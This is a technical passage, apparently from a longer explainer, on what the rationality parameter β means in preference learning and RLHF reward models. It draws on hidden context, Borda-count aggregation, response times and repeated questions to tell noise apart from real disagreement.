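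They also acknowledge that choice data can't distinguish a higher scale from proportionally stronger tastes. Hess and Train think researchers therefore have no basis for claiming to have measured scale. They imagine a study of how people respond to two incentives for buying efficient appliances, rebates and cheap loans. Some people respond strongly to any incentive, which creates a positive correlation between the coefficients for rebates and loans. Others dislike borrowing and therefore want rebates, which creates a negative correlation. If people also differ in scale, those differences add another positive correlation. A researcher who finds an overall correlation of 0.3 can't tell from the choices how much of it comes from each source.

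With ten features there are 45 correlations between pairs of coefficients. The model of Fiebig and colleagues, as researchers usually apply it, has a single parameter, labelled scale, for all of them. This parameter captures as much of the correlation as one parameter can, whatever the cause. A statistically significant estimate therefore shows that coefficients are correlated, but Hess and Train say it is a mistake to report it as evidence of differences in scale. A researcher who also fits a model with all 45 correlations can say, at most, that the data do not rule out scale as the only source of the correlations.

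Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, show the problem in Danish data, in which 2,197 people made 17,020 choices between routes that differed in travel time and cost. When they assumed normally distributed tastes, adding a random scale improved the log-likelihood, a measure of fit, by 307 points, a very large gain for one parameter. They then assumed correlated lognormal tastes, which are always positive and have a long upper tail. Adding the scale now improved the log-likelihood by less than 3 points, and the scale's estimated spread was indistinguishable from zero. A lognormal scale multiplied by a lognormal taste is also lognormal, so the scale could add nothing that the tastes did not already allow. Some or all of the earlier gain may have come from giving the taste distribution a more flexible shape.

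The choice of model also affects conclusions that people act on. An hour of travel time was worth 37.91 kroner in a model where everyone had the same tastes and the same scale, but 8.65 kroner when Hess and Rose let scale vary and kept tastes the same. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, report that some researchers misread such estimates in published papers because they overlooked the role of scale.

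Hess and Rose accept that people may well differ in scale, and they encourage researchers to explain the differences with things they can measure. Louviere's programme has its best evidence for explanations of this kind. In *Modeling the Effects of Including/Excluding Attributes in Choice Experiments*, Islam, Louviere and Burke (2007) randomly assigned students to 32 versions of a survey about pizza and juice. The versions differed in which of seven features, such as delivery time, the descriptions mentioned. Each student decided whether to buy each of 32 products. Leaving a feature out of the pizza descriptions made choices more consistent, and once the model allowed for this, no missing feature had a significant effect on the average appeal of a pizza. For juice, some missing features changed both consistency and average appeal.

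Random assignment means that the difference in consistency came from the survey rather than from differences between the students, but it doesn't settle what the difference in consistency means. Students who read about more features may have answered more erratically, or each feature may have mattered less to them because there were more to consider.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) brought the problem of missing features into RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*, where they called it hidden context. Hidden context is any information that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the learned reward, such as the day of the week, the instructions the annotator was following, or who the annotator is.

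In their framework, an option a has a utility u(a, z) that depends on the context z. The chooser always picks the option with the higher utility in the current context. The learner never sees z, so it sees only how often each option wins across all contexts. Suppose two contexts occur:

| Share of occasions | Worth of A | Worth of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | 0 | A |
| 40% | 0 | 10 | B |
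| Average | 0.6 | 4.0 | |

The chooser is right every time. The learner sees A chosen 60% of the time and, at β = 1, infers that A is better by ln(60/40), or 0.41. An assistant that therefore always sends A delivers 0.6 on average, while always sending B would deliver 4.0. As with a shared bias, neither a different fixed β nor more comparisons would correct the mistake.

No method can fix this from the choices alone. If B were worth 0.5 instead of 10 in the second context, the chooser would make the same choices, but A would now be better on average, with 0.6 to B's 0.2. A method that uses only the choices must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. This is the limit described earlier for pooled votes, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove it for hidden context in general.

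They also prove that standard preference learning gets this ranking right if the hidden part of each option's utility varies independently of the others and with the same distribution for every option, provided that distribution is reasonably ordinary. The example breaks this condition because the worth of B varies by 10 and the worth of A by only 1. Their own, more realistic case also breaks it. In that case, a chatbot advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the low-income minority can afford to study. Standard preference learning nevertheless trains the chatbot to leave it out.

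### The Borda count

With more than two options, the learned ranking depends on each option's average win rate against the others. This is its *Borda count*, a score named after the 18th-century scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it for elections. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference learning ranks options by this score whenever context is hidden. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. When the learner has found the best-fitting rewards, each option's predicted average win rate equals its observed one:

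Borda(a) = average over b of 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

The right-hand side is the same increasing function of r(a) for every option, so the option with the higher Borda count must have the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank three replies A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to both B and C, but A wins only 60% of its comparisons. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, an average of 70%, so the learner gives B the highest reward. Without C in the data, A would have received the highest reward, even though no annotator ranks C first.

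The annotators in the majority could make A win by falsely claiming to prefer C to B, which would lower B's average to 40%. Their answers about B and C would be deliberate misstatements of their preferences rather than careless errors.

Whether the Borda count is a bad rule depends on what developers want from it. Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable replies over ones that some people love and others hate. This can protect a minority from replies it strongly objects to, but it can also favour bland ones. Developers often avoid the question by replacing the annotators' votes on each pair with the majority's choice before training. In the example with two contexts, that would turn A's 60% share into 100% and remove all evidence of the occasions when B was worth 10.

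The theorem describes an ideal case, with unlimited comparisons, opponents drawn at random and a separate reward for every reply. Real reward models are trained on few comparisons and have to generalise. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports that voting also differs in having a fixed list of candidates, whereas a language model can produce an immense range of related replies and changes as developers collect data. The Borda count is therefore best understood as the target of training, and a particular reward model may not match it closely.

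### Two sets of instructions in one dataset

Siththaranjan and colleagues looked for hidden context in a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot replies. For half of the comparisons, annotators had picked the more helpful reply, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on everything, without telling it which instructions applied. They then tried the reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer:

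| Training data | Jailbreaks where the harmful reply scored higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness | r² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% | 0.89 |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% | 0.77 |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% | 0.53 |

An answer to a dangerous question can be both very helpful and very harmful, but the combined model had to express both judgments in one score. It scored the harmful reply higher in a quarter of the cases.

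The last column comes from a new kind of reward model, which gives each reply a range of possible utilities instead of one number. One version predicts a mean and a variance. The researchers then calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within a reply)

The quantity r² is the share of the variation in utility that the visible features explain. It measures much the same thing as β, but it has no unit, because multiplying all utilities by the same number leaves it unchanged. If rewards have a variance of 1 across replies, a softmax learner with β = 1 has an r² of 0.38, and one with β = 2 has an r² of 0.71.

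Mixing the two sets of instructions clearly lowered r², so the method can detect context that nobody recorded. However, a second version of the model, which spreads probability over fixed utility levels, gave different r² values for the same three datasets (0.63, 0.53 and 0.41), so only comparisons within one version are informative. A low r² also doesn't show which features the model is missing.

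The predicted range can make a system more cautious. When the researchers scored each reply by the lowest 1% of its range, the second version ranked the harmful reply higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, and its agreement on helpfulness was 66.2%. Without this caution, it ranked the harmful reply higher in 32.1% of jailbreaks, more often than the ordinary reward model did. The improvement therefore came from avoiding replies on which the two sets of instructions conflicted.

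Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't show whether a split comes from noise, from lasting disagreement between people, or from people who would have declined to choose. If 60% of the choices favour A, answers from two different people conflict 48% of the time, whichever of these is the cause. Asking the same people twice helps separate lasting disagreement from noise. If each person's own answers also conflict 48% of the time, none of the disagreement is lasting, and if they never conflict, all of it is. Asking twice detects context that stays with a person, such as family income, but context that changes from day to day still looks like noise because it makes people contradict themselves.

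Some developers record part of the context and must then decide whether β or the reward should depend on it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* keeps one reward for everyone and learns β as a function of contextual information. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgments about distributing humanitarian aid, instead learns several sets of reward weights and uses the context to choose among them.

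In the example with two contexts, a learner that lets only β vary would set it to 0 in the second context, as it would for a minority of annotators, and so treat the choices that mattered most as random. If the learner let the reward vary, it would send A in the first context and B in the second, for an average of 4.6. But it can do this only if someone has recorded the context and the assistant has access to it when it acts.

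### Adding the missing feature

If a missing feature makes β low, adding it to the model should take variance out of the random term and raise β. Suppose the learner's existing features put A ahead by one unit, so the annotator's 70 choices of A in 100 give a β of 0.85. The learner suspects that the device matters, because A is shorter and easier to read on a phone. It sorts the choices:

| Device | Choices of A | Choices of B | Log-odds of A |
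|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 49 | 1 | 3.89 |
| Laptop | 21 | 29 | −0.32 |

The existing features contribute 1.78, the midpoint of the two log-odds, and the device moves the log-odds by 2.11 in either direction. With the original gap still set to one unit, β has more than doubled, from 0.85 to 1.78. The new value is imprecise, with a 95% range from about 0.8 to 2.8, because it depends heavily on a single choice of B on the phone. But the difference between 98% and 42% is much too large to be chance. If the annotator's inconsistency had nothing to do with the device, both shares would have been near 70% and β would have stayed near 0.85.

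The result is harder to interpret when the new feature is correlated with the old ones. *Logistic regression* explains that leaving out a feature shrinks the other coefficients by adding to the random term, and also biases them up or down if their features are correlated with the missing one. If accurate replies tend to be long and annotators dislike length, a model without length understates how much they value accuracy. Adding length would raise the coefficient on accuracy both by reducing the random term and by removing this bias, but only the first effect is a change in β.

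*Comparing Regression Coefficients Between Models using Logit and Probit* shows how to separate the two effects. The learner fits an intermediate model that adds only the part of the new feature that the old features can't predict. The old features' coefficients change between the original and intermediate models because the scale changes, and between the intermediate and full models because they no longer include part of the new feature's effect.

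Even a useless feature usually raises β a little on the choices used for fitting, because it happens to match some of the noise. A model with a separate feature for each of the 100 choices would fit them all perfectly, and β would be infinite. The learner should check that a new feature also improves predictions of choices that weren't used for fitting. The learner should also add only information that the annotator already had, because the survey about pizza and juice shows that telling people about another feature can make their choices less consistent.

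A rise in β shows that the feature helps to predict the choice, but not that the person values it. If the two rows of the table were "A on the left" and "A on the right" instead of "phone" and "laptop", the counts and the rise in β would be the same, but the assistant should act differently. The side of the screen biases the choice, so the assistant should correct for it and send A every time. The device affects what the annotator needs, so the assistant should send A to the phone and treat the options as almost equally good on the laptop. The learner needs some other basis for deciding whether a feature belongs in the reward or only in its model of how the person chooses.

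### A reading that fits everything

A model might leave out a person's purpose or mood, an unfamiliar word, or a slip of the finger. The omitted-features reading can therefore fit any record of choices. The framework of Siththaranjan and colleagues shows this clearly, because it counts even random errors of judgment as hidden context. Critics can fairly object that if no choice could contradict the reading, it doesn't explain any choice.

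Attributing an odd choice to an omitted feature explains nothing about the annotator until someone names the feature. Until then, saying that something else affected the choice only means that the model predicts this person badly. This reading can also excuse real mistakes, because a learner that assumes every odd choice had a good reason will never correct them. For example, hitting the wrong key can cause an annotator to choose B without any reason to prefer it.

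A low β doesn't show that a person is careless or unskilled, because the same value would appear if the person were perfectly consistent about something the model doesn't measure. This matters whenever developers use β to decide whose answers to keep. Suppose they drop every annotator whose β is below 0.5, including one who is blind, listens to the replies through a screen reader and consistently rejects any reply that contains a large table. The model has no feature for tables, so this annotator's choices look erratic. Dropping this annotator raises the average β of the pool, but it also removes the choices the learner could have used to find out that tables are a problem.

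## Evidence that tells the readings apart

A count of 70 choices of A in 100 fits every reading of β. It doesn't show that A is the better reply on average. Suppose A beats B by one unit of reward on 70% of occasions and loses by three units on the other 30%. An annotator who takes the better reply every time will pick A 70 times in 100, but A's average advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so B is better on average.

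*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) states that choice frequencies reveal no preference between any two options without an assumption about the shape of the random term, and describes this general result as well known among specialists. The softmax rule assumes that the random terms are Gumbel draws. The difference between two such draws has a symmetric distribution, so the option chosen more than half the time is also better on average. This assumption is hard to check because nobody observes the random term directly.

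Lopsided noise can arise naturally when a person's appetite for risk varies from one occasion to the next. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, such a person chooses between one unit of money for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of 20 units. They take the certain payment 60% of the time, but the lottery's average utility is higher by 0.05, because it is at most 0.83 worse when they feel cautious and up to 2.31 better when they feel bold. This average depends on the convention of giving the certain payment a utility of 1 in every mood.

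### What response times add

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues get round the problem by recording how long each answer takes. They assume that people answer faster when the gap on that occasion is larger, whichever option it favours. The learner doesn't need to know the exact relationship, but it must be the same for both options. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, and let F_A(t) and F_B(t) be the shares of the A choices and the B choices that the person makes within t seconds. Then A is at least as good as B on average if

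F_B(t) ≤ (p / (1 − p)) × F_A(t)

at every time t. Multiplying both sides by 1 − p gives a simpler version of the condition: at every deadline, the person must have picked A at least as often as B.

The proof relies on the fact that the fastest answers come from the largest gaps. If A is ahead at every deadline, then for any amount v, A wins by more than v at least as often as it loses by more than v. The average gap is the area between these two frequencies,

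average gap = ∫ [P(A wins by more than v) − P(A loses by more than v)] dv

with v running from zero upwards, so it can't be negative. In the opening example, the difference in brackets is 0.4 for v between 0 and 1. It is −0.3 for v between 1 and 3, because only B ever wins by that much. The area is 0.4 × 1 − 0.3 × 2, which is −0.2 again.

If that annotator takes six seconds when the gap is one unit and two seconds when it is three, 30 choices of B and none of A will take less than four seconds. (The theorem strictly requires gaps that vary continuously, so a few answers would take between two and six seconds.) The condition fails, so the learner doesn't mistakenly conclude that A is better. It can't conclude that B is better either, because B would have to be ahead at every deadline and A has more choices in the end. If the 30 choices of B had been the slow ones, A would have been ahead at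 every deadline, and the learner could have concluded that A is better.

A learner loses little by using this condition when the usual assumptions are correct. If the noise is symmetric, as in the softmax rule, or if choices follow the drift-diffusion model, the better option always satisfies the condition given enough data. With a limited number of answers, the learner also has to allow for chance, since the first answer could be a B.

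The theorem doesn't show which reading is correct, though. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues let the random term stand for noise in perception, changing tastes or differences between people, and their proof covers all three. A learner could therefore establish that A is better on average without knowing whether the choices of B were mistakes.

If the noise is symmetric, the more frequent choice already shows which option is better, and response times add information about pairs that the person has never compared. Suppose an annotator has compared A with B and C with B, 100 times each, and usually rejects B. For A and for C, the learner finds the response time within which the annotator chose that option in 50 of the 100 comparisons. The noisy gap in value between the option and B is above its average in half of all comparisons, and larger gaps produce faster answers, so this time is how long an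 answer takes when the gap is exactly average. If it is four seconds for A and six for C, A's average lead over B is larger, so A is better than C. Mean response times are not a valid substitute for this measure.

If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the learner can predict how often the annotator would pick A over C. Suppose the annotator compares each of C and A with B 100 times. They pick C over B 60 times, with the fiftieth fastest of those choices taking six seconds, and A over B 80 times, 73 of them within six seconds. The prediction is then that they would pick A over C 73% of the time. The softmax rule gives the same figure from the choices alone, because the log-odds of picking A over C are 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98. If the number of A choices within six seconds were far from 73, that would be evidence against the softmax curve, provided the other assumptions hold.

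### How well the method predicts

The method has predicted new choices well in the few datasets where researchers have tried it. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani report in *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* that it predicted 81% of new choices between snacks in the published version of the original paper. They then applied the version for symmetric noise to two datasets of repeated choices between gambles, where it correctly predicted 76% and 72% of choices between pairs not used for estimation. Standard methods, which assume a formula for utility and a specific noise distribution, predicted at most 60% and 59%.

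The advantage disappeared when Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani also assumed the same noise for every pair. This may be because noise differs between pairs, as Thurstone expected. If so, a single β per person is wrong even for simple gambles.

Newer evidence casts some doubt on the link between large gaps and fast answers. In *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?*, Hellmann and Pachur (2026) combined 14 public datasets with 1,388 people and almost 200,000 choices. The link between stronger preferences and faster answers varied considerably across the datasets. The drift-diffusion model fitted response times poorly when people accepted or rejected an offer or chose between simple lotteries, but satisfactorily when both lotteries had several possible prizes. A learner should therefore check the link on its own task before relying on the theorem.

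### Response times in reward learning

The theorem requires many timed answers from one person to the same pair, which RLHF datasets rarely contain. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the order of response times across different pairs. It groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as one annotator's judgments of texts of similar length. It then ranks each group from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give faster comparisons larger reward gaps.

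Each ranking also includes a marker at the bottom with a fixed gap of zero, which teaches the reward model to score the chosen reply above the rejected one. The probability of a ranking is a product of softmax choices, one for each place. If the reward model currently gives two comparisons gaps of 2 and 0.5, the probability of ranking them in that order above the marker is

e² / (e² + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.46

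The reverse order has a probability of only 0.14, so if the annotator was faster on the second comparison, training will adjust the two gaps. When a group contains a single comparison, the method is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

The grouping matters because people work at different speeds. One annotator may spend 20 seconds on clear cases and another 10 seconds on close ones. If the learner ranked all their answers together, it would treat the second annotator's close cases as stronger preferences than the first annotator's clear ones. In simulations where speeds differed between groups, ResponseRank did as well as the Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. Without the grouping it did only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, and a method that converted times directly into gaps did worse.

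Response times performed poorly with real annotators, even within groups. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model replies, with four judgments for each comparison. The best version, which ignored response times and ranked comparisons by how much the four annotators agreed, raised the score on a separate benchmark by 3.0 percentage points. Annotators' own reports of whether a preference was slight or clear added 0.6 points, which could be chance.

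The researchers suspect that the times were uninformative because annotators also had to explain their choices and rate several qualities. Agreement may be a better signal in this dataset, but it isn't a pure measure of how strongly people feel, because annotators can split over a pair even when both groups have strong preferences.

### Slow answers with other causes

Long texts make answers slower without making the preference weaker. An annotator who spends three minutes on two long replies may have a clear favourite by the time they finish reading. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 people to choose between mobile phone contracts. The response times they recorded include both taking in the information and deciding. They also used an eye tracker to measure how long each person looked at each feature,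 and took this as a sign of how much the feature mattered to that person.

Reading time matters less when the same pair comes up repeatedly, because every answer involves the same texts. Distractions also do little harm if they are equally likely before either answer. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that, for common kinds of symmetric noise, the better option still satisfies their condition when random delays affect all answers alike.

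Quick, careless answers are more dangerous. If five of the annotator's 30 choices of B were instant clicks on the right-hand button, B would lead five to nil after the first second, and the condition would fail even if A were much better. Instant clicks on A could lead to a false conclusion, because they would look like strong preferences. A learner can discard answers that are too fast for anyone to have read the replies, but it can't easily recognise someone who reads a little too quickly. As the drift-diffusion examples showed, a less cautious person answers faster and errs more at the same reward gap.

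### Repeating the question

Repetition doesn't require any assumption about response times. The learner shows a pair to the same person several times and then does the same with other people. If people contradict themselves less often than they contradict each other, some of their disagreement is lasting, as Saravanan and colleagues showed. The learner can also calculate how large the lasting differences are:

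variance between people = (conflict between people − conflict within a person) / 2

The variance in how often different people pick A is half the difference between how often two answers from different people conflict and how often two answers from the same person do. If A makes up 70% of all answers, two answers from different people conflict 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If two answers from the same person conflict only 18% of the time, the variance between people is (0.42 − 0.18) / 2 = 0.12. The total variance of a single answer is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so differences between people account for 57% of it. For example, these figures fit a group in which three-quarters of the people pick A 90% of the time and the rest pick B 90% of the time.

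The time between repeats also helps distinguish momentary noise from hidden context. Momentary noise causes as many contradictions after five minutes as after five weeks. Hidden context, such as the annotator's purpose that day, usually stays the same for a few minutes, so the contradictions it causes become more common as the interval grows. Memory can produce the same pattern because people may repeat an answer they remember giving, so the learner should place many other items between the repeats.

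### Does a measured β carry over?

The calibration task described earlier, in which the learner already knows the reward, could distinguish a small reward gap from a lot of noise. This assumes that the person actually pursues that reward in the calibration task and is equally consistent in the real task.

*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* acknowledges that its method assumes researchers can "incept" a reward into someone's head. Its user study also tested only a modest kind of transfer. For each of five rewards, the researchers estimated a person's β from the other four, but the person always navigated the same kind of coloured grid with the same controls. Even within this task, the researchers estimated β separately for demonstrations and comparisons.

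Psychologists have measured whether β transfers between different tasks. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested 291 people aged 8 to 30 on three learning tasks in a single session. In one task, participants learned which of two flowers each butterfly preferred. In another, they looked for a coin in one of two boxes, and the winning box switched without warning. In the third, they learned which of three buttons went with each picture. The average of 1/β was 0.095 in the butterfly task and 0.33 in the box task, which correspond to β values of about 10.5 and 3.0 for the same people.

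The absolute values may exaggerate the problem, because a coin in a box may not feel as rewarding as a correct flower. Some of the apparent noise could also be deliberate exploration. Ranking people within each task avoids the difference in units. People who chose more erratically in the butterfly task also tended to do so in the box and button tasks, but how erratically they chose in the box task did not predict how erratically they chose in the button task, or vice versa. Eckstein and colleagues then simulated people whose parameters were the same in every task. For two of the three pairs of tasks, the simulated people's noise estimates were more strongly related than the real people's, so estimation error doesn't fully explain the weak transfer. In a 2021 opinion piece, some of the same researchers had already argued from published studies that such parameters transfer less well than many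 researchers assume.

Pike, Board and colleagues (2026), in *The recoverability, reliability, and generalizability of reward processing parameters*, found a similar pattern in 548 people who did five other tasks. Of these, 115 repeated the tasks two weeks later, and most of their parameters were fairly stable. Inverse temperatures from different tasks were only moderately correlated, at about 0.35 at most, even after the researchers allowed for measurement error. The β from one task therefore accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the β from another.

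β can also change within a task. In the experiment behind *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, the fitted β was lower when outcomes were noisier, but it didn't change when the chances of winning shifted more often. This makes it less likely that the switching boxes alone explain the low β in the study by Eckstein and colleagues, who suggest that frequent switches called for more exploration.

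These tasks all involve learning or gambling for small rewards, and judging language model replies may be different. But they give no reason to expect a β from a points game to apply to an annotator's daily work. It would be safer to estimate β from pairs with a known better answer, mixed into that work on the same topics and in the same format.

### What each reading predicts

The table below covers these tests and three from earlier sections: raising the stakes, adding recorded features to the model, and replacing A with A+, a slightly improved version. All predictions concern the annotator who picked A 70 times in 100. "Either" means the reading makes no clear prediction.

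Some tests are only useful in combination. Suppose A beats B by one unit in some contexts and loses by three in others, and the learner cannot see the context. Improving A by a tenth of a unit then changes none of the choices, which is the same result inner conflict would give. Response times can help tell the two apart, because a person whose preference depends on context has a clear favourite on each occasion and should answer quickly, while a conflicted person hesitates. The learner can also ask whether the person feels torn.

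Three pairs of readings remain hard to separate. Only the known-reward test distinguishes near-indifference from cognitive noise, and it is decisive only if β carries over. Cognitive noise also looks the same as an omitted, unrecorded feature that changes from moment to moment. Raising the stakes would separate these two only if the learner knew whether the feature's effect also grew. Low model confidence is hard to separate from omitted features because a missing feature is one way a model can be wrong.

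| Reading | Same person, minutes apart | Skilled people | Answer times | Known reward | Higher stakes | Recorded features | A+ usually beats | No test reliably separates it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-indifference | Varies | Either | Slow | Consistent | No extra care | No help | A and B | Cognitive noise |
| Inner conflict | Varies | Either | Slow | Consistent | Either | No help | Only A | None |
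| Non-attitude | Varies | Either | Either | Consistent | No extra care | No help | Neither | None |
| Cognitive noise | Varies | Vary too | Slow | Erratic | No extra care | No help | A and B | Near-indifference; omitted features that change from moment to moment |
| Expertise | Varies | Reliably pick A | Either | Consistent on familiar topics | No extra care | No help | Either | None |
| Effort | Varies | Either | Quick | Either | More care | No help | Either | None |
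| Model confidence | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either | Either | Omitted features |
| Omitted features | Stable if the feature is | Either | Quick if the feature matters a lot | Consistent | Either | Help if they include the missing one | Often only A | Cognitive noise; model confidence |
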